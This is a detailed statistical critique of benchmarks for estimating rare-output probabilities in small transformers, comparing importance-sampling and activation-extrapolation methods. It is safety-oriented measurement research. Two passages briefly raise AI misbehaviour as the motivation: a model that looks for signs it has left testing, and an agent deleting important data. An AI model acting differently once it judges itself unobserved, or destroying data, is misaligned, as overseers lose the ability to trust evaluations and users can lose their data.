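Every target in Wu and Hilton's testbed has a reference probability of at least 10^-9. A method could report 10^-9 for an event whose true probability is 10^-15, and the test would never reveal it. The Itakura–Saito loss for that report would be

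10^-6 − ln(10^-6) − 1 = 12.8.

If a tenth of the targets were like this, they would contribute about 1.3 to the method's average loss, nearly twice the 0.68 by which MHIS leads QLD on the four-layer model.

Leaving these events out favours any method that tends to overestimate, and QLD is the obvious candidate. Parulekar and Liu found that it overestimates most for the rarest targets in the band. They also published its losses without a fitted correction, using a version of their loss almost identical to Itakura–Saito. QLD's average loss is between 3.1 and 6.2 in 16 of the 24 cells. If all its estimates in a cell were too high by the same factor, those losses would correspond to factors of about 60 to 1,300. These results measure overestimation only inside the band, so the claim that it continues or worsens below 10^-9 is an inference from the trend.

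GA-AMLS and QLD could both give a positive probability to a token that the model never outputs. GA-AMLS samples from a smooth distribution fitted to the activations, and Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that some of the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any real input. The same is true of QLD's artificial vectors. ITGIS and MHIS can't make this mistake, because they return zero until they find a real input that triggers the target. A test doesn't measure this advantage if every target has already occurred at least five times.

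The remedy is to add control targets whose probabilities are known to be tiny. The reference run already provides some, in the tokens it never hit. The Good–Turing formula gives their average expected hit count as n_1/n_0, where n_1 is the number of tokens with one hit and n_0 the number with none. If a cell has 20,000 tokens with no hits and 200 with one, the tokens with no hits have an average expected count of 0.01, which corresponds to an average probability of 2.3 × 10^-12. At most 1% of them can have more than 100 times that average, so at least 99% have probabilities below 2.3 × 10^-10. A method that typically reports 10^-7 for these tokens therefore greatly overestimates their probabilities.

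Scoring the controls takes some care, because a sensible report of zero would have an infinite Itakura–Saito loss. If u is an upper bound on the true probability, the tester can charge

u/q − ln(u/q) − 1

when the estimate q is above u, and nothing otherwise. This never exceeds the true loss. With u = 2.3 × 10^-10, a report of 10^-7 costs 5.1. The tester should use raw estimates here. Wu and Hilton's fitted transformation lifts zeros to a value typical of the band, which would make the importance-sampling methods look like overestimators on the controls.

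Tokens that never appear in the samples reveal gross overestimation, but they can't be used to test a method at 10^-15, because the upper bound on any one token's probability is too loose. Testing at that level requires an event whose probability the tester can calculate.

### Targets that search cannot find

The SHA-256 example shows that estimating an event's probability can be much easier than finding an input that produces it. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a particular 256-bit hash, yet the probability of that hash is 2^-256, or about 10^-77.

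An event with probability 10^-77 is far outside the band, but a weaker version fits inside it. If the model outputs the target whenever the first 27 bits of the hash are zero, the probability is 2^-27, or 7.5 × 10^-9. The reference run would find about 32 triggering inputs, while an estimator limited to 65,536 inputs would have a 0.05% chance of finding one. No known search would do better than random sampling. The band therefore includes events that are hard to search for, as long as brute force can find them within a few billion tries.

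Small transformers trained on ordinary text may not produce such events. Parulekar and Liu's plots do show that ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest targets. This could mean that nothing guides a search towards the triggering inputs, but a poor temperature or too few steps would also produce zeros. A tester can distinguish these explanations by starting some of MHIS's random walks from triggering inputs that the reference run found. If those walks keep finding triggers while ordinary walks never find any, the difficulty lies in the search.

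If the natural targets are all easy to search for, the test favours ITGIS and MHIS. This is an inference from the design, since no published comparison of the four methods includes targets built to be hard to search for.

#### Planting a target

A tester can plant such targets. Take inputs with eight positions, each filled independently with one of 101 equally likely tokens, numbered 0 to 100. Group the positions into four pairs, and say that a pair passes if its two numbers add up to a multiple of 101. Whatever the first number is, exactly one value of the second makes the pair pass, so the chance is 1/101. The chance that all four pairs pass is

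(1/101)^4 = 9.6 × 10^-9.

The tester then adds to the model a small hand-written component that makes the target the top choice when all four pairs pass. The tester builds two versions of this component to isolate the effect of search. In the gradual version, each passing pair raises the target's logit a little. In the all-or-nothing version, the logit changes only when all four pass. The same inputs trigger the target in both versions, with the same probability.

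MHIS should find the target in the gradual version. Even a walk that proposes replacement tokens blindly needs only about 840 steps on average to complete all four pairs, if it keeps every pair it has completed. Wu and Hilton run 32 walks, and each takes 1,024 steps before recording starts. In the all-or-nothing version, the walks get no guidance and visit about 98,000 inputs in total, so the chance of finding a trigger is about 0.09%.

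(That total is half as many again as the nominal budget, because Wu and Hilton don't count the discarded early steps. Both importance-sampling methods also compute gradients, which require backward passes through the model that QLD doesn't need. These allowances favour importance sampling on any target.)

Activation extrapolation can fail even when a planted target defeats search. Suppose the gradual version stores the four pass-or-fail results separately in the model's last activation. An estimator could then measure each pair's pass rate and multiply the four rates. Each pair passes in about 649 of 65,536 inputs, which is enough to estimate the product to within about 8%. But if the target's lead depends only on the number of passing pairs, QLD's chosen direction will capture all the information about that number. The second part then contributes nothing, and QLD does no better than naive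 sampling. In the all-or-nothing version, the last activation might contain only the final yes or no, leaving no partial progress to extrapolate from.

The same construction can supply control targets with probabilities below the band. With seven pairs, the probability is 9.3 × 10^-15, and it is known exactly without brute-force sampling.

Planted events may not be representative of natural ones. Ordinary training changes a model gradually in directions that improve its predictions, so it may rarely produce behaviour that depends on something like a hash. If so, a poor result on planted targets would be weak evidence of how importance sampling performs on natural ones. However, one case that worries Wu and Hilton is a model that looks for signs that it has left testing, and there might be nothing to guide a search towards those signs. We don't know which kind of event is more common among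 dangerous behaviours.

A test should report separate averages for planted and natural targets. Combining them in a single score requires choosing their proportions, and that choice can make either family of methods score higher. The designer should also plant events in several ways, because a single construction might suit one estimator's assumptions.

### Tuning on commoner targets

Wu and Hilton tuned the importance-sampling temperatures on tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, above the band. They expect that tuning on more and rarer tokens would "moderately improve" both methods.

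An idealized case shows why the best temperature changes with rarity. Suppose the target's logit is normally distributed across inputs, and the target becomes the top choice when its logit is c standard deviations above average. Weighting inputs by exp(logit/T) shifts the distribution upwards, and the best shift is close to c standard deviations. c is about 3.7 for a target with probability 10^-4 and about 6.0 for one with probability 10^-9. A temperature tuned at 10^-4 is therefore about 1.6 times too high at 10^-9, which is roughly one step on the grid Wu and Hilton searched.

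With the temperature chosen for a probability of 10^-4, only about 1% of samples would trigger the target at 10^-9, compared with about half at the best temperature. The method would need 19 times as many samples for the same precision. But its relative standard error with 65,536 samples would be only about 4%, so the poor choice of temperature is tolerable in this simple case. Real logits, however, depend on combinations of tokens, so sampling that favours the target too weakly might produce no triggering inputs at all.

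The practice therefore probably favours methods whose settings don't depend on rarity, such as QLD, over ITGIS and MHIS. This is an inference supported by Wu and Hilton's expectation, but they didn't publish results from tuning on rarer tokens. If they are right, importance sampling's lead over QLD in their results is slightly too small.

Parulekar and Liu used the same range of tokens to choose GA-AMLS's random moves and the shape of its fitted distribution. On the tuning tokens, switching from the heavy-tailed Student-t distribution to a normal one raised the loss by a median factor of about five. They then varied the heaviness of the tail on 12 targets from each of three input distributions in the two-layer model, and counted how often the estimate was at least a thousand times too low. The results for the hexadecimal inputs were:

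| Fitted distribution | Targets at least 1,000 times too low |
| --- | --- |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom (heaviest tail) | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (the published setting) | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

Tuning on more common tokens led to the right main choice, since the normal distribution would have performed very badly here. It may not have found the best tail, but 8% of 12 targets is only one target, so the evidence for 3 degrees of freedom over 5 is very weak. The setting mattered much less on the other two input distributions.

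Tuning this way is reasonable, as Parulekar and Liu argue, because someone who needs a rare-event estimate for a real model has no reference probabilities in the rare range but can measure more common tokens by naive sampling. Measuring a token's probability of 10^-5 to within 10% takes about 10 million inputs, and the same inputs can be used for every token in the vocabulary. Tuning on the rare range would produce better scores, but nobody could reproduce them in practice.

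Tuning uses computation that the budget leaves out. If each trial used the full 65,536 model calls, trying nine temperatures on 100 tokens would take 59 million calls for each method in each cell, compared with 17 million for testing 256 targets.

A tester can measure how much the practice matters by repeating the temperature search on separate tokens from inside the band and comparing the final losses. The more common tokens should still determine the official settings. A better way to close the gap is to let developers submit a rule instead of a fixed temperature. For example, a method could lower its temperature until a tenth of its samples trigger the target. Such a rule adapts to each target without reference probabilities, though the trial samples would count towards the budget.

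### What the fitted transformation gives away

Wu and Hilton fit their transformation, a·x^c + b, to the other targets in the cell. Those targets all come from the same band, so the fit reflects the range in which the answer must lie.

This helps most when a method returns zero, because a zero alone doesn't distinguish a probability of 10^-8 from one of 10^-80. ITGIS and MHIS return many zeros, so they should benefit more than methods that rarely do.

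#### The ranking without the fit

Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates. The table compares their results with Wu and Hilton's, giving the eight input distributions equal weight in the average. "Asymmetric" is Parulekar and Liu's version of the Itakura–Saito loss with a small shift, and "symmetric" is their main loss, which penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally when they are off by the same factor. Losses are comparable only within a row.

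| Model | Scoring | QLD | GA-AMLS | ITGIS | MHIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | Fitted, Itakura–Saito | 1.70 | Not tested | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| | Raw, asymmetric | 7.87 | 670 | 83,800 | 312,000 |
| | Raw, symmetric | 67.3 | 17.3 | 225 | 456 |
| Two layers | Fitted, Itakura–Saito | 2.09 | Not tested | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| | Raw, asymmetric | 2,017 | 20,500 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| | Raw, symmetric | 53.7 | 50.8 | 443 | 453 |
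| Four layers | Fitted, Itakura–Saito | 2.16 | Not tested | 1.92 | 1.48 |
| | Raw, asymmetric | 857 | 4,547 | 538,000 | 279,000 |
| | Raw, symmetric | 47.0 | 27.6 | 707 | 380 |

Without the fit, both importance-sampling methods do worse than QLD and GA-AMLS on every model. QLD is best under the asymmetric loss. Under the symmetric loss, GA-AMLS clearly beats QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties with it on the two-layer model. That tie is due entirely to the hexadecimal inputs, where GA-AMLS has a loss of 273. On the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS has an average loss of 19.1, compared with 51.9 for QLD.

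One of Wu and Hilton's findings holds under all three kinds of scoring. ITGIS has a lower loss than MHIS on the one-layer model and a higher loss on the four-layer model.

The importance-sampling losses depend on the shift that keeps the loss finite at zero. When Parulekar and Liu varied this shift over four orders of magnitude, the losses of the two importance-sampling methods fell steeply as it grew, and their ranking against the other methods changed at the largest shifts. GA-AMLS had the lowest symmetric loss at every shift for the one-layer and four-layer models. QLD had the lowest asymmetric loss at the shift used in the table and at all larger ones.

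#### Fit, loss and code

Between the two sets of results, Parulekar and Liu removed the fit, changed the loss and corrected QLD's code. The published results separate the effect of changing the loss from the effects of the other two changes.

Wu and Hilton also scored their methods by squared error between logarithms, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, and refitted the transformation for that loss. With this fit and the original code, QLD still had a higher average loss than both importance-sampling methods on every model (3.82, 4.94 and 4.98, compared with 2.22, 3.23 and 4.04 for ITGIS and 3.29, 3.16 and 2.81 for MHIS).

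In the raw scores, switching between the symmetric and asymmetric losses changes which of QLD and GA-AMLS does better on the one-layer and four-layer models, but importance sampling does worse than both under either loss. The choice of loss therefore does not explain why importance sampling lost its lead.

That leaves the fit and the code, which nobody has varied separately. The bug was in the routine that chooses the direction along which QLD splits the activations. This routine searches for the shortest activation vector that gives the target a higher logit than every other token. It should tolerate tiny violations of that condition, but a sign error made it require a small margin instead. Wu and Hilton mention a few minor bugs in this tolerance, which they found after running their experiments, and don't expect them to have affected the results. Parulekar and Liu report an improvement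 but don't give results for the old and new code side by side.

Removing the fit must account for at least part of the change. The best constant uses no QLD code, and its Itakura–Saito loss in the testbed is never above 3. ITGIS and MHIS beat this constant on average on every model when the fit is used, but their average losses rise to the tens or hundreds of thousands without it. Even the old version of QLD would probably have beaten them on raw scores, unless the bug made it return zero very often.

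A tester could settle this by running both versions of QLD on the same recorded activations and scoring each with and without the fit. Parulekar and Liu report that the corrected version takes about 1.3 seconds of computing per target on the two-layer model. At that speed, running both versions on all 5,926 targets would take only four to five hours, plus the time to record the activations.

#### How much the band alone is worth

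Removing the fit creates a different problem, because a constant guess based only on the band then has a lower average loss than any method's raw estimates. Guessing 10^-7 for every target is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, so the symmetric loss on any single target is at most 16.2. The average loss is about 4.6 if the targets are spread evenly over the band, compared with 17.3 for the best method in the table.

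The same thing happens with the asymmetric Itakura–Saito loss, where QLD's raw loss is higher than the best constant's in all 24 cells. After the fit, though, QLD beats the constant on average on every model. Its raw estimates are often far too high, but they do distinguish rarer targets from more common ones. Raw scores mostly measure the size of a method's errors and fitted scores mostly measure whether it can tell targets apart, so users need to see both.

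A developer who knows the band could also exploit raw scoring by replacing every estimate below 10^-9 with 10^-9. For a target at 10^-7, this would cut the loss of a zero estimate from about 300,000 to about 94, even though the new estimate would contain no more information about the model.

The best defence is to calibrate each method only on information that a real user would have. The tester can fit a and c on tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, then apply the result to the rare targets without refitting. This would correct an error that is the same at every level of rarity, and the exponent c would also correct one that grows by a constant factor with each tenfold drop in probability. It would not correct an error on the rare targets that departs from the trend on the more common tokens. Each developer should also state in advance what value their method returns when it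 finds nothing. Control targets with probabilities below the band penalise a developer who chooses a convenient value from inside it.

### Events with a convenient score

Single-token targets are easy to verify, and their logits can guide a search. Even when a target is far from the top choice, its logit shows how close it is. ITGIS, MHIS, QLD and GA-AMLS all depend on the logits.

Many events of practical interest have no such score. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model writing buggy code, as judged by GPT-4. GPT-4's final answer is yes or no, and the tested model has no logit for "this program is buggy", so none of the four methods could run on such an event without modification. Testing on single-token targets therefore favours all four over naive sampling and over methods that can learn from examples of the event.

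Yang and colleagues face the same issue with random completions. Iterative Unalignment trains an altered model on a smooth stand-in for the event, and they deliberately used informative stand-ins so that they could study the rest of the method. They set out what a good stand-in needs:

- It varies among texts in which the event doesn't happen, so that training has something to follow from the start.
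- Raising it tends to make the event more likely.
- It is high for every important way the event can happen. If it misses some of them, the altered model may almost never produce those texts, and the estimate will usually be too low.

When the target output is a single token, its average log-probability meets these requirements almost by definition. A stand-in is much harder to find when the target is an agent deleting important data, because it must cover every combination of commands that could do so. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition, such as the agent issuing a delete command. In preliminary experiments, their method still worked with stand-ins that were broader than the event, but its error grew as the mismatch increased.

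The choice of events also determined which methods they compared. They left out Angell and colleagues' activation-steering method and Zhao and colleagues' form of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to steer generation towards high-scoring texts, though they did test other variants of twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Leaving these two out was reasonable, because when the event is a plain yes or no, both need examples in which it happens, and at a probability of 10^-9 ordinary sampling won't supply any. But for harmful answers, a tester might have plenty of examples, perhaps from a less careful model, and no good stand-in. The omitted methods could then have the advantage.

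Wu and Hilton's comparison also leaves out twisted sequential Monte Carlo, an importance-sampling method that the Alignment Research Center says might have outperformed ITGIS and MHIS. The Center says the team didn't implement it because they were more interested in activation extrapolation. The published comparison between the two families may therefore understate how well importance sampling can perform.

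Requiring that someone can verify the answer also rules out most events that are very rare and depend on a slow or unreliable judge, since a reference run would need billions of judgements. Estimators would arguably be most useful for these events. The bias towards methods that use a score is inferred from how those methods work, because no one has compared the same estimators on matched events with and without a good signal.

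A tester can measure this bias on targets that are easy to verify by weakening the search signal. For the event in which GPT-2 produces "the", "was" and "village" in any order, the tester could train Iterative Unalignment on a stand-in that rewards only "village". The event and its reference probability stay the same, so any increase in error comes from the weaker signal. In Wu and Hilton's testbed, the tester could run MHIS with a related word's logit instead of the target's, but still count a hit only when the target is the model's top choice.

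The best way to avoid favouring one estimator is to state what information each method receives and to compare methods that receive the same information. One part of the test could provide a score, another could provide triggering inputs from the reference run, and a third could provide neither. For a target with probability 10^-7, the reference run would already have produced about 430 triggering inputs. The third part would show how much of the advantage over naive sampling remains when the only information a method receives is whether the event happened.

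### Effects and checks

| Effect | Favoured method | Evidence | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No targets below the band | QLD and other methods that overestimate | Inferred; QLD's overestimation inside the band is measured | Score raw estimates on tokens with no hits and on planted events of known probability |
| Few targets that resist search | ITGIS and MHIS | Inferred | Compare gradual and all-or-nothing planted targets |
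| Tuning on commoner targets | QLD and other methods without rarity-dependent settings | Inferred | Repeat the tuning on separate tokens from inside the band |
| Fitted transformation | ITGIS and MHIS | Measured, but together with the code correction | Score both versions of QLD with and without the fit |
| Error in QLD's original code | QLD's competitors | Parulekar and Liu report an improvement without separate figures | Run both versions on the same activations |
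| Asymmetric or symmetric loss | QLD under the asymmetric loss, GA-AMLS under the symmetric one | Measured | Publish both scores |
| Events with a convenient score | Methods that use logits, gradients or a smooth stand-in | Inferred | Weaken the search signal and keep the event the same |

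## How many targets, input distributions and models a ranking needs

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on 5,926 targets, but these come from only eight input distributions and three models, so the ranking may be less precise than the number of targets suggests. If MHIS does badly on Spanish tokens, testing it on 256 Spanish targets is enough to establish that, but gives little evidence of how it would do on French ones.

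### More targets or more distributions

Targets in the same cell share a model, a source of inputs and a fitted transformation, so a method's errors on them tend to be correlated. QLD also uses the same 65,536 recorded activations for every target in the cell. If that sample contains unusually many extreme activations, QLD's estimates will be too high for many targets at once.

Suppose a tester measures the gap between two methods' losses on m targets from each of D distributions. The variance of the average gap is

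B/D + W/(D × m),

where B is the variance between distributions and W is the variance among targets within a distribution. Adding targets shrinks only the W term. Luck in QLD's shared sample counts towards B, since no number of extra targets will average it out.

In the published losses for the four-layer model, the gap between ITGIS and MHIS has a variance of 0.61 across the eight distributions, which estimates B + W/m. Wu and Hilton don't give losses for single targets, so W has to be assumed. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2 among the targets in a cell, W is 4, W/m is 0.016 and B is about 0.595. The table shows the standard error of the average gap for several designs.

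| Distributions | Targets per distribution | Total targets | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 256 | 2,048 | 0.276 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 20,480 | 0.273 |
| 16 | 128 | 2,048 | 0.198 |
| 64 | 32 | 2,048 | 0.106 |

Using ten times as many targets reduces the standard error by about 1%, while spreading the original 2,048 targets over 16 distributions reduces it by 28%. Even if the assumed standard deviation were 5 instead of 2, ten times as many targets would reduce the standard error by only about 7%.

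Treating the 2,048 targets as independent would give a standard error of 0.047, about six times too small. The average gap of 0.44 would then appear to be more than nine standard errors from zero instead of 1.6.

Compute also matters, because every new distribution needs its own reference run. The number of targets per distribution that gives the most precision for a fixed amount of compute is

m = √((cost of a distribution / cost of a target) × (W/B)).

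A reference run takes 2^32 model runs. Testing ITGIS and MHIS on one target takes about 2.5 × 2^16 model runs, since MHIS discards a third of its samples. With the values of W and B above, the best m is about 420, so 256 was a sensible choice. Raising m to 2,560 targets would add about 9% to the model runs and reduce the variance by 2%, while adding a ninth distribution would add 12.5% to the model runs and reduce the variance by 11%.

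Slow estimators limit how many targets are practical in each cell. Parulekar and Liu report that GA-AMLS takes 408 seconds per target on the two-layer model, so 256 targets take 29 hours per cell and 2,560 would take 12 days. A tester who includes such a method should use fewer targets in each cell and more cells.

### The published losses, compared in pairs

Some distributions are hard for every method. The fairest comparison therefore subtracts one method's loss from the other's on each distribution and works with the eight differences. For ITGIS minus MHIS on the four-layer model, these are:

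| hex | camel | colon | if | caps | english | spanish | icl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.23 | −0.20 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.75 | −0.31 | −0.53 | 1.75 |

Their mean is 0.44 and their standard deviation is 0.78. The paired t statistic divides the mean by its standard error:

t = 0.44 / (0.78/√8) = 1.6.

With eight differences, t must be above 2.36 or below −2.36 to be significant at the 5% level. The observed gap could easily arise by chance between two methods that are equally good on average.

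The next table applies the same test to the main comparisons. The t values are new calculations from the losses Wu and Hilton published. Each entry gives the mean difference with t in brackets, and a positive number means the second method named has the lower loss. The last column is calculated after averaging each distribution's differences over the three models.

| Comparison | One layer | Two layers | Four layers | Average of the models |
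| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant − GLD | 0.13 (3.6) | 0.09 (3.0) | 0.14 (3.8) | 0.12 (5.1) |
| GLD − QLD | 0.66 (4.5) | 0.41 (3.4) | 0.32 (1.8) | 0.46 (3.5) |
| QLD − ITGIS | 0.33 (1.6) | 0.40 (3.5) | 0.24 (3.5) | 0.32 (3.8) |
| QLD − MHIS | 0.15 (0.8) | 0.44 (1.8) | 0.68 (2.7) | 0.42 (2.1) |
| ITGIS − MHIS | −0.18 (−0.8) | 0.04 (0.2) | 0.44 (1.6) | 0.10 (0.6) |

A small, consistent difference can be better evidence than a large, erratic one. On the four-layer model, MHIS leads QLD by 0.68 and GLD leads the best constant by only 0.14, but GLD's lead has the higher t-statistic. GLD's lead has a standard deviation of 0.10 across distributions, and GLD beats the constant on seven of the eight. MHIS's lead has a standard deviation of 0.73 and ranges from 1.84 on icl to −0.42 on spanish.

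The evidence that GLD beats the constant is firm, but the difference may not be important, since GLD's loss is about 5% lower. The lead is also unsurprising, because GLD's fitted formula can reproduce any constant when one of its parameters is set to zero.

Pairing two methods' losses by distribution helps most when both methods have high losses on the same distributions. Wu and Hilton's chart of average losses has a separate standard-error band for each method. On the four-layer model, the average losses of QLD and ITGIS differ by 0.24, with standard errors of 0.13 and 0.15. The bands overlap, which makes the two methods look hard to distinguish, but the standard error of the paired difference is only 0.07 because their losses rise and fall together. Pairing doesn't help compare ITGIS with MHIS, because their losses on that model are almost uncorrelated.

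#### Which claims the evidence supports

Most of Wu and Hilton's published ordering holds under their own scoring. ITGIS beats QLD, and QLD beats GLD, on all eight distributions when results are averaged over the three models.

MHIS's lead over QLD is less certain. It passes the 5% threshold on the four-layer model but not on the other two or on the average over models. The 24 cells are not independent, because the same eight distributions appear with each model. For example, QLD beats MHIS on spanish at all three sizes, which is much closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Averaging over the models first avoids counting it three times and gives t = 2.1. Treating all 24 cells as independent would give t = 3.1, well past the threshold for 24 differences.

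ITGIS may do better on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones, but eight distributions are too few to tell. Neither method has a significant lead on any of the three models. Because the claim is about how the gap between the methods changes with model size, the right test subtracts each distribution's ITGIS–MHIS gap on the one-layer model from its gap on the four-layer model. The average change is 0.63 in MHIS's favour, with a standard deviation of 1.09 and t = 1.6.

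These tests treat the eight distributions as a random sample from a wider population, but Wu and Hilton chose them by hand, and three of the eight use token frequencies from Python code. If methods behave similarly on all Python-based inputs, there are effectively fewer than eight independent distributions and the t values are too high.

#### GA-AMLS and QLD

The same test gives paired t values of 4.4, 0.1 and 1.1 for Parulekar and Liu's comparison of GA-AMLS with QLD on one-, two- and four-layer models under their symmetric loss. Only GA-AMLS's lead on the one-layer model is significant.

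The hexadecimal inputs are the main reason. On the four-layer model, GA-AMLS does better on six distributions and slightly worse on english, but its loss on hex is 88 higher than QLD's. Without hex, t would be 3.4 on the remaining seven. A tester can't drop a distribution after seeing the results, but can decide in advance to use a test less sensitive to a single extreme value. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard choice for comparing two methods over several datasets, replaces each difference with its rank by size. Here it gives p = 0.25, meaning that equally good methods would produce a result at least this lopsided a quarter of the time. More distributions would show whether hex is a rare exception or part of a common kind of failure.

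### How many distributions would be enough

A test with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For a paired comparison at the 5% level, the number of distributions this takes is approximately

D = 7.85 × (standard deviation / mean difference)² + 2.

If the published means and standard deviations were exactly right, the comparisons would need the following numbers.

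| Comparison | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Distributions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QLD − MHIS, four layers | 0.68 | 0.73 | 11 |
| ITGIS − MHIS, four layers | 0.44 | 0.78 | 26 |
| Change in ITGIS − MHIS from one to four layers | 0.63 | 1.09 | 26 |
| ITGIS − MHIS, one layer | −0.18 | 0.64 | 100 |
| ITGIS − MHIS, two layers | 0.04 | 0.72 | 2,200 |

The last row is best treated as a tie. Resolving a difference of 0.04 would take 2,200 distributions, which is more than anyone would run, and someone choosing between the two methods wouldn't need to know which is slightly better.

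Eight distributions give 80% power only for differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. For ITGIS and MHIS on the four-layer model, that is a gap of about 0.9, or a third of the constant's loss. The current testbed can therefore detect small differences between methods that behave alike, but only very large differences between erratic methods.

The numbers in the table are rough because they rely on estimates from only eight distributions. For a standard deviation estimated as 0.78, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 1.59, so detecting a gap of 0.44 could take from 13 to about 100 distributions. The gap is also uncertain. If the true gap were half as large, the test would need about four times as many distributions.

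### Testing every pair of methods

Comparing four methods and the best constant with one another takes ten pairwise tests. If all five were equally good, ten tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive much more than 5% of the time. Holm's correction limits that chance to 5%. It compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.05/10 = 0.005, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

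Eight distributions are too few to combine this correction with an exact sign-flip test. The test assumes that, if two methods are equally good, each of the eight differences could as easily have had the opposite sign. The p-value is the fraction of the 2^8 = 256 possible sign combinations that give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. Even if one method wins on every distribution, the real combination and the one with every sign flipped both count, so p can't be lower than 2/256 = 0.0078. No pair can pass, because this is above the 0.005 threshold. A ninth distribution would lower the minimum to 0.0039.

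The paired t test has no such minimum, because it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution. On the four-layer model, four of the ten pairs remain significant under the t test after Holm's correction: MHIS against GLD, and MHIS, ITGIS and GLD against the constant. Neither importance-sampling method's lead over QLD remains significant. When the losses are averaged over the three models, eight pairs remain significant, including ITGIS against QLD. MHIS against QLD and MHIS against ITGIS do not.

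The exact test gives weaker evidence for MHIS than the t test does, even before any correction. For MHIS's lead over QLD on the four-layer model, 12 of the 256 sign combinations are at least as extreme as the observed one, so p = 0.047, compared with 0.033 from the t test. The t test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and eight differences are too few to check this well, so a result that depends on that assumption should count for less.

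Another common approach is to rank the methods on each distribution and compare their average ranks. On the four-layer model, these are 1.5 for MHIS, 2.0 for ITGIS, 3.1 for QLD, 3.5 for GLD and 4.9 for the constant. Under the Nemenyi test, which corrects for making all ten pairwise comparisons, two average ranks must differ by about 2.2 for the difference to be significant. The two importance-sampling methods, MHIS and ITGIS, each differ significantly from the constant, but no other pair does. Ranks ignore how much the methods differ on each distribution, which limits the effect of outliers but reduces statistical power when there are so few distributions.

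A tester who cares about only three comparisons can avoid most of this by naming them before running the estimators. The first threshold is then 0.0167, and the exact test can reach it with eight distributions.

### Repeating the runs

Every estimator except naive counting on a fixed sample makes new random choices on each run, so some of the variation between targets might be due to chance in a single run. If so, averaging several runs would make a comparison more precise without adding targets.

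Parulekar and Liu tested this for GA-AMLS and QLD, running each method five times on 264 targets. Ten cells (all eight distributions on the two-layer model, and hex on the other two) supplied 24 targets each, spread across the range of probabilities. The other 24 are targets that GA-AMLS had underestimated most in its original run, eight from each of the three cells where this happened most often. They are a good check because, if the original estimates had been too low by chance, the new estimates would have been closer to the truth.

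They measured variation in orders of magnitude, using the base-10 logarithm of the estimate.

| | GA-AMLS | QLD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median standard deviation between runs on the same target, by cell | 0.00 to 0.10 | At most 0.04 |
| Standard deviation of average error across targets, by cell | 0.7 to 3.1 | 0.6 to 1.8 |

A standard deviation of 0.10 corresponds to a factor of about 1.3, 0.7 to a factor of 5, and 3.1 to a factor of more than 1,000. Differences between runs account for at most 1.2% of the variance of the error in any cell. Nearly all of the scatter therefore comes from the methods' errors varying from target to target, and more runs would not reduce it. New targets are a better use of the compute, and new distributions are better still.

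The five runs may not show how much the estimates depend on which inputs were sampled. Both methods worked from stored activations, and Parulekar and Liu don't mention recording new ones for each run, so all five runs may have used the same set. In an idealized case where QLD's two parts are independent and contribute equally, a new set of 65,536 activations would typically shift its estimate for a target at 10^-7 by about 0.13 orders of magnitude. That is small compared with the differences between targets, but all the targets in a cell share the same set, so some of the error would not average out across them. Recording new activations for each run would measure this error and take only 65,536 model calls per cell.

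The study also doesn't cover ITGIS or MHIS. Their results could vary more from run to run, because a single rare input with a large weight can dominate an importance-sampling estimate, and MHIS's random walks can get stuck in different places. A tester should rerun each method on a few dozen targets before deciding that one run is enough.

### What three models can show

The testbed has only one model of each depth, and the three are alike in width, vocabulary and training data. A difference between the one-layer and four-layer models could be an effect of depth or a peculiarity of one model that would disappear after retraining with a different random seed.

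The ITGIS–MHIS gap rises with depth, from −0.18 to 0.04 to 0.44. But three numbers in random order have a one in six chance of being in increasing order, so the pattern alone is weak evidence. Wu and Hilton's explanation, that larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, makes the trend more plausible but isn't independent evidence for it.

If each model counts as a single observation, an exact sign-flip test on three models has only 2^3 = 8 combinations, so p can't be lower than 2/8 = 0.25 and no result can be significant. Six models would lower the minimum to 0.031. A t test on three models can give a significant result, but it would rely almost entirely on the assumption of normality, and models picked for their different depths aren't a random sample.

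The published losses still give a rough idea of where the variation comes from. An analysis of variance of the 24 ITGIS–MHIS gaps gives a variance of 0.05 between models, 0.12 between distributions, and 0.39 for effects specific to one combination of model and distribution. The last is largest because the methods' relative performance on a distribution often changes from one model to the next. On the english distribution, for example, MHIS leads by 0.75 in the one-layer model and trails by 0.46 in the two-layer model.

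With M models and D distributions, the variance of the overall average gap is

(variance between models)/M + (variance between distributions)/D + (combination variance)/(M × D).

The next table gives the resulting standard errors, again assuming a standard deviation of 2 among the targets in a cell.

| Models | Distributions | Targets per cell | Reference runs | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
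| 3 | 8 | 256 | 24 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 8 | 2,560 | 24 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 48 | 0.182 |
| 6 | 8 | 256 | 48 | 0.180 |
| 6 | 16 | 256 | 96 | 0.143 |

Doubling the number of models helps about as much as doubling the number of distributions. However, the estimate of the variance between models comes from only three models, so it could be several times too low. If it is, adding models would help more than the table suggests.

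These figures would apply only to similar models. Testing six more small transformers from the same family would make the ranking more reliable for that family, but averaging over any number of them would not show how the methods rank on a model a thousand times larger. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that nobody has tested whether GA-AMLS's pattern of errors persists at modern scale.

### Networks drawn at random

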